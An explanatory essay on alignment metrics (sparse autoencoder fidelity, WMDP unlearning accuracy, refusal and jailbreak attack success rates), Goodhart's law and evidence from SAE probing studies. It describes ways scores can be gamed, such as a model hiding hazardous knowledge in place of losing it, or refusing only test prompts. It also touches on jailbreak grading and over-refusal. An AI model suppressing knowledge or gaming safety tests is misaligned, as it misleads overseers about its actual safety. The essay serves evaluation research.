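# Alignment metrics that are easy to compute but may measure the wrong property

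## What the metrics compute and why they are used to rate research agendas

Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to keep them from helping people do harm. It divides into research agendas, which are lines of work with a shared goal and methods. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model, unlearning researchers try to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, and others train models to decline harmful requests. All of them report progress using metrics that are easy to compute, but each of these metrics can improve without any progress toward the agenda's goal.

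In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured unlearning with a multiple-choice test on biology relevant to weapons. Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, answered 65.5% of the questions correctly before they applied their unlearning method and 29.3% afterward. Blind guessing would get 25%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.0%.

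This result shows that the model now picks the right letter on this test little more often than it would by guessing. The knowledge may also be gone, but a model that still had it and had only stopped producing it in response to questions of this form would get the same score. Li and colleagues raise this possibility, and ran further checks on the model's internals because of it.

### Proxies, validity and reliability

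The target property of an agenda is what its researchers aim to achieve, which for Zephyr-7B is the absence of hazardous knowledge. The accuracy figure is a proxy metric, a quantity that researchers compute in place of the target property. Social scientists have long made this substitution. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), describe how they handle "constructs", abstractions such as socioeconomic status that they cannot observe and must infer from available data.

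Alignment is unusually hard to measure directly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that the direct test would be to deploy an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it misbehaves. Nobody can run that test safely, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty evaluations or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much the results apply to the system they care about.

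Validity is the degree to which a metric tracks its target property. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the score. For the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim can fail because the task represents the phenomenon badly or the metric scores the task badly. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of validity. Alignment benchmarks have the added difficulty that they often target properties, such as "harmlessness", whose definitions are disputed.

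Reliability is the degree to which a metric gives the same value when someone repeats the measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, describes it as the stability of scores over time. A metric can be highly reliable and still have very low validity. Running the Zephyr-7B test twice under the same settings will give practically identical results, because the scoring takes the most probable of four letters without random sampling. But repeating the test doesn't show whether the knowledge has gone.

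*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests a partial solution. When many benchmarks are meant to measure the same capability, their separate errors should partly cancel, and a suitable statistical model can combine them to estimate the capability itself. This seems right for mathematical reasoning, which has many tests. It helps much less when a field relies on one test, or when all the tests share a flaw, because averaging does not remove it.

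### Why evaluability matters to a scorer

A scorer is anyone who rates agendas, for example to decide which to fund or to hand to AI researchers. A scorer may rate an agenda's evaluability, which is how easily and reliably one can tell whether its results are good. This matters because AI systems can now do research whose results a program can check. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude to work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They call this problem "outcome-gradable", unlike most alignment research, because success is a single number, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for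 about $18,000. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, then gave agents ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, partly because public benchmarks already measure these by proxy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls such work "number go up". He considers it easier to evaluate than ordinary experimental science, and much easier than conceptual work, where the main check is to think hard and argue. An agenda with a clear number therefore attracts effort, and it attracts more when a scorer gives full credit for the number. If the number's validity is doubtful, the scorer should apply a discount, a reduction in that credit, though people dispute which agendas are easy to evaluate.

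### Sparse autoencoders: sparsity and reconstruction

When a language model processes a piece of text, each layer produces an activation for every word or word fragment, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Single entries in the list rarely correspond to anything a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form in two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

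h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix W_E, adds learned offsets b_E, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU operation). The output h is a longer list than x. Each entry of h is a latent, a learned unit meant to correspond to one concept, and most latents should be zero for any given word. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained had between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own column of W_D, which is that latent's direction, and adds the results and an offset b_D to get x̂, the reconstruction of x.

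Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of all the latents, so every active latent raises the loss, and the constant λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Training also holds the columns of W_D at a fixed length. Without this constraint, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking every latent and lengthening its column to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

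SAE papers usually plot two quantities against each other. L0 is the average number of latents active at once, so lower means sparser; the usual range is 20 to 200. (Training uses the sum of sizes instead because a plain count gives gradient descent no slope to follow.) Against L0 stands reconstruction fidelity, how closely the output matches the original activation. Some papers give the squared error as it is. Others give explained variance, which compares that error with the error from outputting the average activation x̄ every time:

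explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that does no better than the average scores 0.

Loss recovered works differently. Researchers put x̂ back into the running model in place of x and look at how well the model still predicts the next word:

loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)

Each H is a cross-entropy loss, an average penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next word in the text. H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H0 is the loss when zeros replace it.

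Suppose these are 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5 (invented figures). The score is then (2.7 − 10.5) / (2.5 − 10.5), or 0.975. A worse SAE that raises H* to 3.3 still scores 0.90, although the model now gives the correct word, on (geometric) average, less than half the probability it gives without the SAE. The score depends heavily on the loss when the activation is zeroed out, and that loss can be very high.

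Researchers settled on sparsity and fidelity because they can measure both without a list of the true concepts inside a language model, which nobody has. The target property, though, is understanding, which means latents that a person can interpret and that faithfully represent the model's internal state. Karvonen and colleagues regard the sparsity–fidelity curve as necessary but not sufficient for that. They point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by acting as a lookup table with one entry per activation, but nobody would learn anything from it.

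### Unlearning: accuracy on what the model should lose and keep

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge. The method uses two sets of text, a forget set covering what the model should lose and a retain set covering what it should keep. Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the research papers that the test questions were based on, and their cybersecurity forget set from GitHub documents. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training minimises the sum of a forget term, which pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards those of a novice in the subject, and a retain term, which penalises any change in its activations on the retain set. The test questions are not used in training.

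Those questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might use a model, then wrote four-choice questions on the knowledge the attacker would need. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost over $200,000 to develop. In one version of the paper, Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions and call their unlearning method CUT. In another, they report 3,668 and call the method RMU, the name later papers use.

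WMDP leaves out questions that were too sensitive to publish and instead tests precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy score is a proxy in two ways, because the questions stand in for more hazardous ones and the choice of a letter stands in for what the model knows. There is some evidence that the first substitution works. Both before and after unlearning, models scored about the same on 122 withheld biology questions as on the published ones.

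To score the test, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as its answer. With four options, chance accuracy is 25%, so a score near 25% counts as successful unlearning. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to apply its knowledge. Unlearning research depends on the first claim holding even for a model that someone has deliberately altered in a way that lowers its score.

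A method could easily get a low score by damaging the whole model, so there is also a retain measure, usually accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across many academic subjects. LLMU, one of the rival methods in the comparison, lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 59.5%, while MMLU fell to 45.2% and the model's conversation score dropped from 7.33 to 1.00. CUT did far better at both forgetting and retaining, but its small average loss on MMLU hid large losses in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. Researchers still use the same two measures. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its method with RMU by WMDP accuracy, where lower is better, and MMLU accuracy, where higher is better.

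The Center for AI Safety's public summary, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, says that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", unlike safeguards that only teach a model to suppress what it knows.

### Refusals and attack success

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. A high rate looks good when the prompts are harmful, but refusing a harmless prompt is itself a failure, called over-refusal. The rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used.

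To measure attack success rate, researchers rewrite a set of forbidden prompts with a jailbreak (a technique for getting round safety training) and collect the model's responses. The attack success rate is the share of responses that a grader counts as successes, so it depends heavily on the grader.

The crudest grader searches each response for stock refusal phrases and records a successful attack if it finds none. The attack success rate is therefore 100% minus the measured refusal rate, and a refusal in unusual words counts as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many studies had counted any response short of an explicit refusal as a success. Other graders are language models. Some give a yes-or-no answer on whether the response was harmful, some score it on a scale, and some are classifiers that researchers have fine-tuned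 for the job.

Souly and colleagues built a grader of their own that follows a rubric. A language model reads the forbidden prompt and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal (1) or not (0), and marks it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both marks to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a response agrees to help and then trails off into nonsense, the phrase search counts it as a fully successful attack, while the rubric gives it a score of roughly zero. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same kind of grader and the same prompts. The rubric is almost as easy to use as the phrase search. It can grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar.

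The target property is the prevention of harm. For the three agendas, a table is the easiest way to see how each metric differs from the claim it is used to support.

| The number | What it literally measures | The property claimed |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction fidelity at a given L0 | How closely a sum of a few learned directions matches a model's activations, or preserves its next-word predictions | The latents correspond to concepts, and people can use them to understand the model |
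| WMDP accuracy near 25%, with MMLU accuracy nearly unchanged | How often the most probable of four letters is the right one, on hazardous topics and on general ones | The hazardous knowledge is gone from the model and the rest remains |
| High refusal rate or low attack success rate on harmful prompts | The share of responses to a fixed set of prompts that a particular grader labels as refusals or as harmful answers | The model does not give people useful help in doing harm |

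## Why a score can improve when the property it stands for does not

### Perfect scores without the property

For each of the three agendas, one can easily describe a model that gets a perfect score but has none of the property the score is meant to measure. Such a model is a degenerate optimum of the metric.

The SAE with one latent per activation is the clearest example. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than a body of text produces activations, but a milder form of the same problem occurs at ordinary sizes. Karvonen and colleagues describe it as feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for each concept activates both on the word "pig". Another SAE could add the mammal direction to its pig latent and keep a second latent for all mammals except pigs. It would reconstruct the activation equally well with one active latent instead of two, which counts as an improvement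 on the sparsity–fidelity curve. But anyone who took the second latent to mean "mammal" would be wrong about pigs. A latent for words starting with S might also be active on 95% of them and inactive on the other 5% for no visible reason.

A model that refuses every prompt has a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts but is useless. Adding harmless prompts to the test reveals the problem, because the model refuses those too. Even then, a model could get a perfect score on both sets by refusing only the exact harmful prompts in the test and answering everything else, including other harmful prompts.

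A model that keeps its knowledge but picks a letter at random whenever a question concerns hazardous biology would pass both the WMDP and MMLU tests for unlearning. (A score far below 25% would be a bad sign, since a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently.) A SAEBench test with a related weakness forces biology-related latents to negative values and gives credit if WMDP accuracy falls while MMLU accuracy holds. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that steering a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, so most of the concept may remain despite a good score.

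A single counterexample, constructed without any data, is enough to refute the claim that a perfect score guarantees the property. But it doesn't show how close real models come to the counterexample. Anyone who typed a question into the model that refuses everything would notice the problem within a minute. The suppressing model is more worrying because no equally quick check exposes it.

### How a scale can flatter a result

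Loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose the original loss is 2.5, the loss with the SAE in place is 3.2, and the loss with zeros in place of the activation is 12. The SAE raises the loss by 0.7 and the zeros raise it by 9.5, so the score is 1 − 0.7/9.5, or 92.6%.

By contrast, perplexity roughly doubles, from 12.2 for the original model to 24.5 with the SAE. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which equals the number of equally likely next words that would produce that loss.

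The score looks good because its zero point, the loss after zeroing the activation, is so high. A loss of 12 corresponds to a perplexity of about 163,000, the same as guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of that size. If zeroing the activation had raised the loss only to 6, an SAE that did the same damage would score 80%. Even a score of 99% on the original scale would leave perplexity 10% higher than without the SAE.

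A small difference between two high refusal rates can mean a large difference in how many harmful requests get answered. Out of a million harmful requests, a model that refuses 99% answers 10,000, while one that refuses 99.9% answers 1,000.

A reader who has the three losses can correct the inflated score with simple arithmetic. The correction doesn't settle whether doubled perplexity matters for understanding, because the SAE may have lost many small details that help prediction while its latents remain perfectly informative about the concepts a researcher cares about.

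### What a measure misses and what else it picks up

Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures a construct, such as socioeconomic status. A measure can fall short of construct validity by missing part of the construct or by responding to something else.

All three metrics, to some extent, leave out part of the property they stand for and also depend on something else. WMDP accuracy doesn't measure abilities a model can only show at length, such as diagnosing why a procedure went wrong. It also depends on how well the model handles lettered options, so damage to that skill alone would lower the score. MMLU has the same format, so its score would also fall if the damage were general, but not if it were confined to biology. Searching for refusal phrases doesn't measure whether a response is useful, and the result depends on the response's wording. Squared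 reconstruction error doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret the latents, and a large but uninteresting component of the activation can dominate it.

Psychologists often check a test more simply, by correlating its scores with an outcome they can observe, such as later job performance. The correlation is the validity coefficient r, and r² is the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, from the National Academies Press, cautions that r does not fully describe the relationship and holds for the group studied. Alignment researchers seldom have a comparable outcome to observe. If they do measure r across today's models, it may not hold for models built once people are optimizing for the metric.

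### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. In its basic model, someone wants a high value of a goal G but can see only a metric M, so they keep the options for which M exceeds a threshold.

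In the **regressional** case, the metric M equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high M also favors noise that happens to raise the score. Suppose a team trains 100 models, each of which would answer 5% of harmful requests in the long run, and tests each on 313 prompts. If chance affects each model independently, the best of the 100 will have a measured attack success rate of roughly 2%, though it is no safer than the others. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the earlier post by Garrabrant that introduced the four categories, advises choosing the top scorer anyway and estimating its true value with a second measure whose errors are independent. Here that would mean testing the model on fresh prompts.

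**Extremal failure** occurs when a metric's relationship to the goal changes at extreme values. Earlier work found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200, so reducing L0 from 1,000 to 100 probably makes latents more interpretable. Pushing it towards 1 without losing fidelity leads to the lookup table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

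**Causal failure** occurs when someone acts on the metric by a route that bypasses the goal. In an ordinary model, knowledge leads to the choice of the right letter, which leads to high accuracy. If an intervention changes the choice of letter directly, accuracy no longer carries information about knowledge. Garrabrant points out that causal failure disappears when people only select among existing options without intervening. WMDP accuracy could therefore be a good way to compare how much biology ordinary models know but a poor way to judge unlearning.

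In the **adversarial** case, a second party has its own goals. If funders rank developers by attack success rate on a public set of prompts, a developer can improve its score by training on those prompts or close variants. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. This can happen without dishonesty, because public prompts can get into training data by accident.

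*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for scoring because regressional failure, which comes from ordinary noise, makes a gain smaller than it looks, while the other three mechanisms can remove the gain altogether. Identifying the mechanism behind a particular result takes data, and the taxonomy doesn't help with it.

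### What selecting by a proxy gains

For regressional failure it is possible to calculate the loss. Let P be the proxy and T the target, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

T = rP + √(1 − r²) ε

where ε is a standard normal variable independent of P. Choosing the candidate with the highest P leaves the average of ε at zero, so the expected target value of the winner is r times the expected maximum of P.

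For n = 100 independent candidates, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* approximates the expected maximum as 2.51. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter formula, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which yields 2.50. The gain is therefore about 2.5r standard deviations of the target.

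With r = 0.9 the gain is 2.26, close to what a perfect measure would give. With r = 0.3 it is 0.75, and the winner is below average on the target about one time in five. Treating the winner's proxy score as its target score would overestimate the target score by 0.25 standard deviations when r = 0.9 and by 1.75 when r = 0.3.

Searching a hundred times more candidates doesn't make up for a weak proxy. With r = 0.3, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the gain from 0.75 to only 1.16, because the expected maximum of 10,000 candidates is only 3.85. Raising r to 0.46 with 100 candidates gives about the same gain.

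Even with a good proxy, the top scorer is often not the best candidate. Among 100 candidates, r has to be about 0.91 before the top scorer has an even chance of also being best on the target. This matters little, because at r = 0.9 the top scorer is still excellent on average.

A constant bias also does no harm when scores are used only for ranking. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) models the choice among proposals ranked by noisy estimates, and finds that less noise leads to better choices but that adding the same error to every estimate doesn't change them. For this reason, the zero point of loss recovered, which inflates scores, doesn't affect a ranking of SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. It does matter for comparisons across models or against an absolute standard.

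All these figures assume that the distribution stays normal in the extreme tail, that the candidates are drawn independently from the population in which r was measured, and that nobody has intervened on the proxy. Under these assumptions, if r is positive, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected target value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) saw the true score rise and then fall as they optimised a proxy. Simple normal noise cannot produce that fall, so they attributed it mainly to extremal failure.

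*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a formula that drops the normality assumption. Let Q(u) be the average target value of candidates at quantile u of the proxy, so that u = 0.99 means a score higher than 99% of candidates get. Choosing the best of N then gives an expected target value of

V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

The factor N u^(N−1) puts more weight on the top of the range as N grows. For N = 100, 63% of the weight falls on the top 1% of proxy scores and 95% on the top 3%. The result therefore depends mostly on how good those few candidates are, and r measured over the whole population is a poor guide to that.

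Suppose 1% of candidates are degenerate and outscore all the others on the proxy, while the proxy and target correlate at 0.9 among the remaining 99%. The highest-scoring of 100 random candidates will be degenerate 63% of the time. But a researcher who estimated the correlation from 20 random candidates would have an 82% chance of seeing no degenerate ones, and would then report that the proxy is excellent.

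Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general result for scores that have no upper limit and equal the true value plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal curve, then raising the selection threshold far enough brings the average true value of the selected options back to that of an option chosen at random, because huge errors produce almost all of the highest scores. If the error has light enough tails and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without bound as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies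 also depends on the tail of the error.

These theorems don't establish which kind of tail a given metric has. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models (networks trained to predict what people prefer), and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They still think real errors probably depend on the true value. Accuracy and refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so the danger with these metrics is a small group of degenerate candidates that score near that limit.

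### When researchers work towards the measure

When funders reward a score, researchers also change what they work on, so the candidates are no longer fixed. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem in employment contracts. The model can explain why a firm might pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to incentives. A job contains several tasks, and the firm can measure only some of them. If it pays for those, a responsive worker takes effort away from the others, and the firm may lose more than it gains.

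The economist George Baker developed a related model in which the measure itself is distorted. Applied to unlearning, a researcher might divide effort between removing knowledge (a₁) and suppressing answers (a₂), at a cost of (a₁² + a₂²)/2. Together, these actions add f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the goal and g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ to the score. A researcher who receives b for each point of score chooses a₁ = b g₁ and a₂ = b g₂. The researcher therefore puts effort into each action in proportion to what it adds to the score, regardless of what it adds to the goal.

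If the funder sets b as well as possible, the net benefit is cos²θ times what a perfect measure would give, where θ is the angle between the arrows (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂). Suppose only removal has value, so f = (1, 0). If both actions raise the score equally, g = (1, 1), and the funder gets half the possible benefit. If suppression raises the score three times as much as removal, g = (1, 3), and the funder gets a tenth. If suppression also does some harm, for example by giving people false confidence, f might be (1, −0.5). With g still at (1, 3), every positive reward then makes things worse, and the funder should ignore the score.

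The angle is a different quantity from the correlation r. Two measures can correlate strongly across existing AI models because both depend on model size, even if the changes a researcher can make affect only one of them. A noisy measure can still steer effort correctly if its angle is zero. The values of f and g above are invented, and this analysis cannot supply real ones. It does suggest that a scorer should ask of any metric what the easiest way to raise it is, and whether doing so would also advance the goal.

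### Imperfect measures under low pressure

An imperfect measure may still be useful as long as nobody optimises it very hard. Manheim and Garrabrant say the importance of these effects depends on how much people optimise the proxy. *Embedded Agency* adds that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, and that optimising too hard leads out of the typical range.

The reply is largely right, and the example with 1% degenerate candidates gives an idea of how much pressure is too much. Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates picks a degenerate one only 2% of the time, compared with 63% when choosing the top scorer of 100. Garrabrant recommends a compromise called quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the high scorers instead of taking the top one. Picking at random from the top ten of the 100 lowers the risk to about 10%, and a sound winner is still about 1.6 standard deviations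 above average on the target.

It is hard to know how much selection pressure a score has been under. If two teams each try 50 settings and publish only their best result, most of the selection has happened before a scorer compares the two. How much a scorer discounts a result should therefore depend on the number of attempts behind it as well as on the quality of the metric.

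## Comparing sparse autoencoder scores with performance on practical tasks

Researchers can test whether SAEs with better proxy scores are also more useful by comparing SAEs with different scores on a practical task, ideally alongside another method of doing the same task. Several groups have run such tests since the start of 2025, mostly on Google's open Gemma 2 models, and most of the results cast doubt on the proxies.

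### The metrics in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new kinds of SAE reported little beyond sparsity and fidelity. They trained over 200 SAEs and scored them on eight metrics. The SAEs cover seven architectures, which differ in how they enforce sparsity or in the loss they minimise. The metrics are loss recovered, the unlearning test that uses WMDP, and six that examine the latents.

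In automated interpretability scoring, a language model judge reads passages that activate a latent and describes the latent. It then uses that description to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent and which are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

Sparse probing tests whether a predefined concept, such as positive sentiment, has its own latent. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. In sparse probing, the probe's only inputs are the k latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1, where high accuracy means that a single latent tracks the concept well.

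The feature absorption metric detects the fault described earlier, in which a "mammal" latent is inactive on "pig". It tests latents for a word's first letter, which anyone can check, and finds words where the main latent fails to activate and other latents represent the letter instead.

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether researchers can change one fact without disturbing related ones. They copy some latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at preserving the related ones.

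Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one that should identify people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. Researchers set a few gender-related latents, usually 20, to zero and measure how much the classifier improves at identifying professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes, each with its own classifier. Zeroing the latents for one class should make that class's classifier worse and leave the others unchanged.

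### Better reconstruction with worse separation

Matryoshka SAEs train nested groups of latents. Each group must reconstruct the activation by itself, with larger groups adding detail, so broad concepts are more likely to keep their own latents. At an L0 below 100, this architecture ranked fifth of seven on fidelity, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Yet at an L0 between 40 and 200, it ranked first on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

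The original ReLU architecture had the lowest fidelity, measured by loss recovered, and also scored worst on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Fidelity therefore seems reasonable for rejecting a poor SAE but not for choosing among decent ones.

When Karvonen and colleagues widened SAEs from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, fidelity and automated interpretability generally rose in every architecture, but absorption got worse in all of them and SCR fell in most. In Matryoshka SAEs, absorption worsened only slightly and SCR generally rose. Widening probably had these mixed effects because a wider SAE splits a concept into many narrow latents. Each latent is easy to describe, but no small group of them captures the whole concept. Zeroing 20 latents also changes a smaller fraction of a wide SAE, but SCR still declined with width when the researchers zeroed more. Every SAE trained on the same amount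 of text, so the wider ones had less text per latent, which may have contributed.

This result shows that checking one proxy against another can fail to reveal a problem. Fidelity and automated interpretability improved together while the separation of concepts got worse, so someone who compared the two scores would have become more confident.

Matryoshka's five wins call for some caution. The metrics overlap because most of them measure how cleanly an SAE separates concepts. The advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, perhaps because that model represents professions and demographics only weakly. The SAEs scored nearly the same on sparse probing, and a 2026 audit has since examined how far SAEBench's metrics can be trusted. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, so even the best of 200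 SAEs can be the wrong tool for a task.

### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with ordinary methods for training probes. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The probes predicted the answer from Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token (word or word fragment) of the text. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

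The baselines were five standard methods that use the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two answers. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's set of methods, which they call a "quiver", would improve the final AUC. The practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and uses it on new data. Choosing on validation data makes the test fair, because anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will get a good score partly by luck.

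With plenty of data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without SAEs. An extra option can make results worse if it looks best on the validation data by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a small set of meaningful latents might keep a probe from fitting noise. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, and flipped up to half the training labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

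For eight of the tasks, the researchers also used different kinds of text for training and testing. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and one latent did it almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent was not active on the French phrase. Its automatic description was "mentions of living rooms", which readers would take to cover both languages.

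Less sparse SAEs gave better probes, although sparsity is one of the two proxies that SAE papers try to improve. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight architectures published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight upward trend in probing performance, which was not statistically significant. Most new architectures in this period aimed to improve fidelity at a given sparsity. If improving fidelity had made SAEs much more useful for probing, the trend should have been easy to see.

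Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. This may have put SAEs at a disadvantage, since they might do best at a different layer. The team did repeat the core experiments on another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The results also depended on the strength of the baselines. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using the highest value each latent reached in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted this approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% after they gave the baselines a good way to use the whole text as well, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from weak baselines.

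### Detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompt

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ran a similar test on a single safety task, detecting harmful requests from users. They wanted a probe that could do this even when a request came with a jailbreak that the probe had not seen in training.

They used 4,046 training examples and tested on 3,850 examples from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful request still counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

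An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt not seen in training. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. SAE probes using about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on new kinds. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

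They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, and it did significantly worse on the new prompts. The SAE had therefore lost information about harmful intent. A fidelity score can't detect this because it measures only the size of the error, not which information is missing.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE, whose latents matched all of the model's concepts exactly, might fail this test. A probe restricted to a few of those latents might not generalise better than one that uses everything. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. He would find it fairer to have a person read the latents' descriptions and choose which ones the probe may use.

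Another commenter called the linear probe "in some sense the optimal tool for the job". When researchers have clean labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe can search every direction in the activations for the one that best separates them. An SAE probe works from a lossy copy of the activations and has far fewer directions to choose from. The commenter added that the model's concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent that matched the model's concept would then score lower, even though it would be the more interesting discovery.

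This explains why a linear probe should do better on familiar data, as Smith and colleagues had expected. It is a weaker explanation for new kinds of prompt, where a probe with more freedom has more chances to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. However, Smith and colleagues had used SAE probes to find such patterns, such as prompts from one source ending in brackets, and removed them before the comparison. They admit that this biases the comparison against SAEs.

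A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that the large gap implied the SAEs had not found the right concept. That seems reasonable for anyone who wants to detect harmful intent. The SAEs may have been at fault, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent to find.

### Steering a model towards a concept

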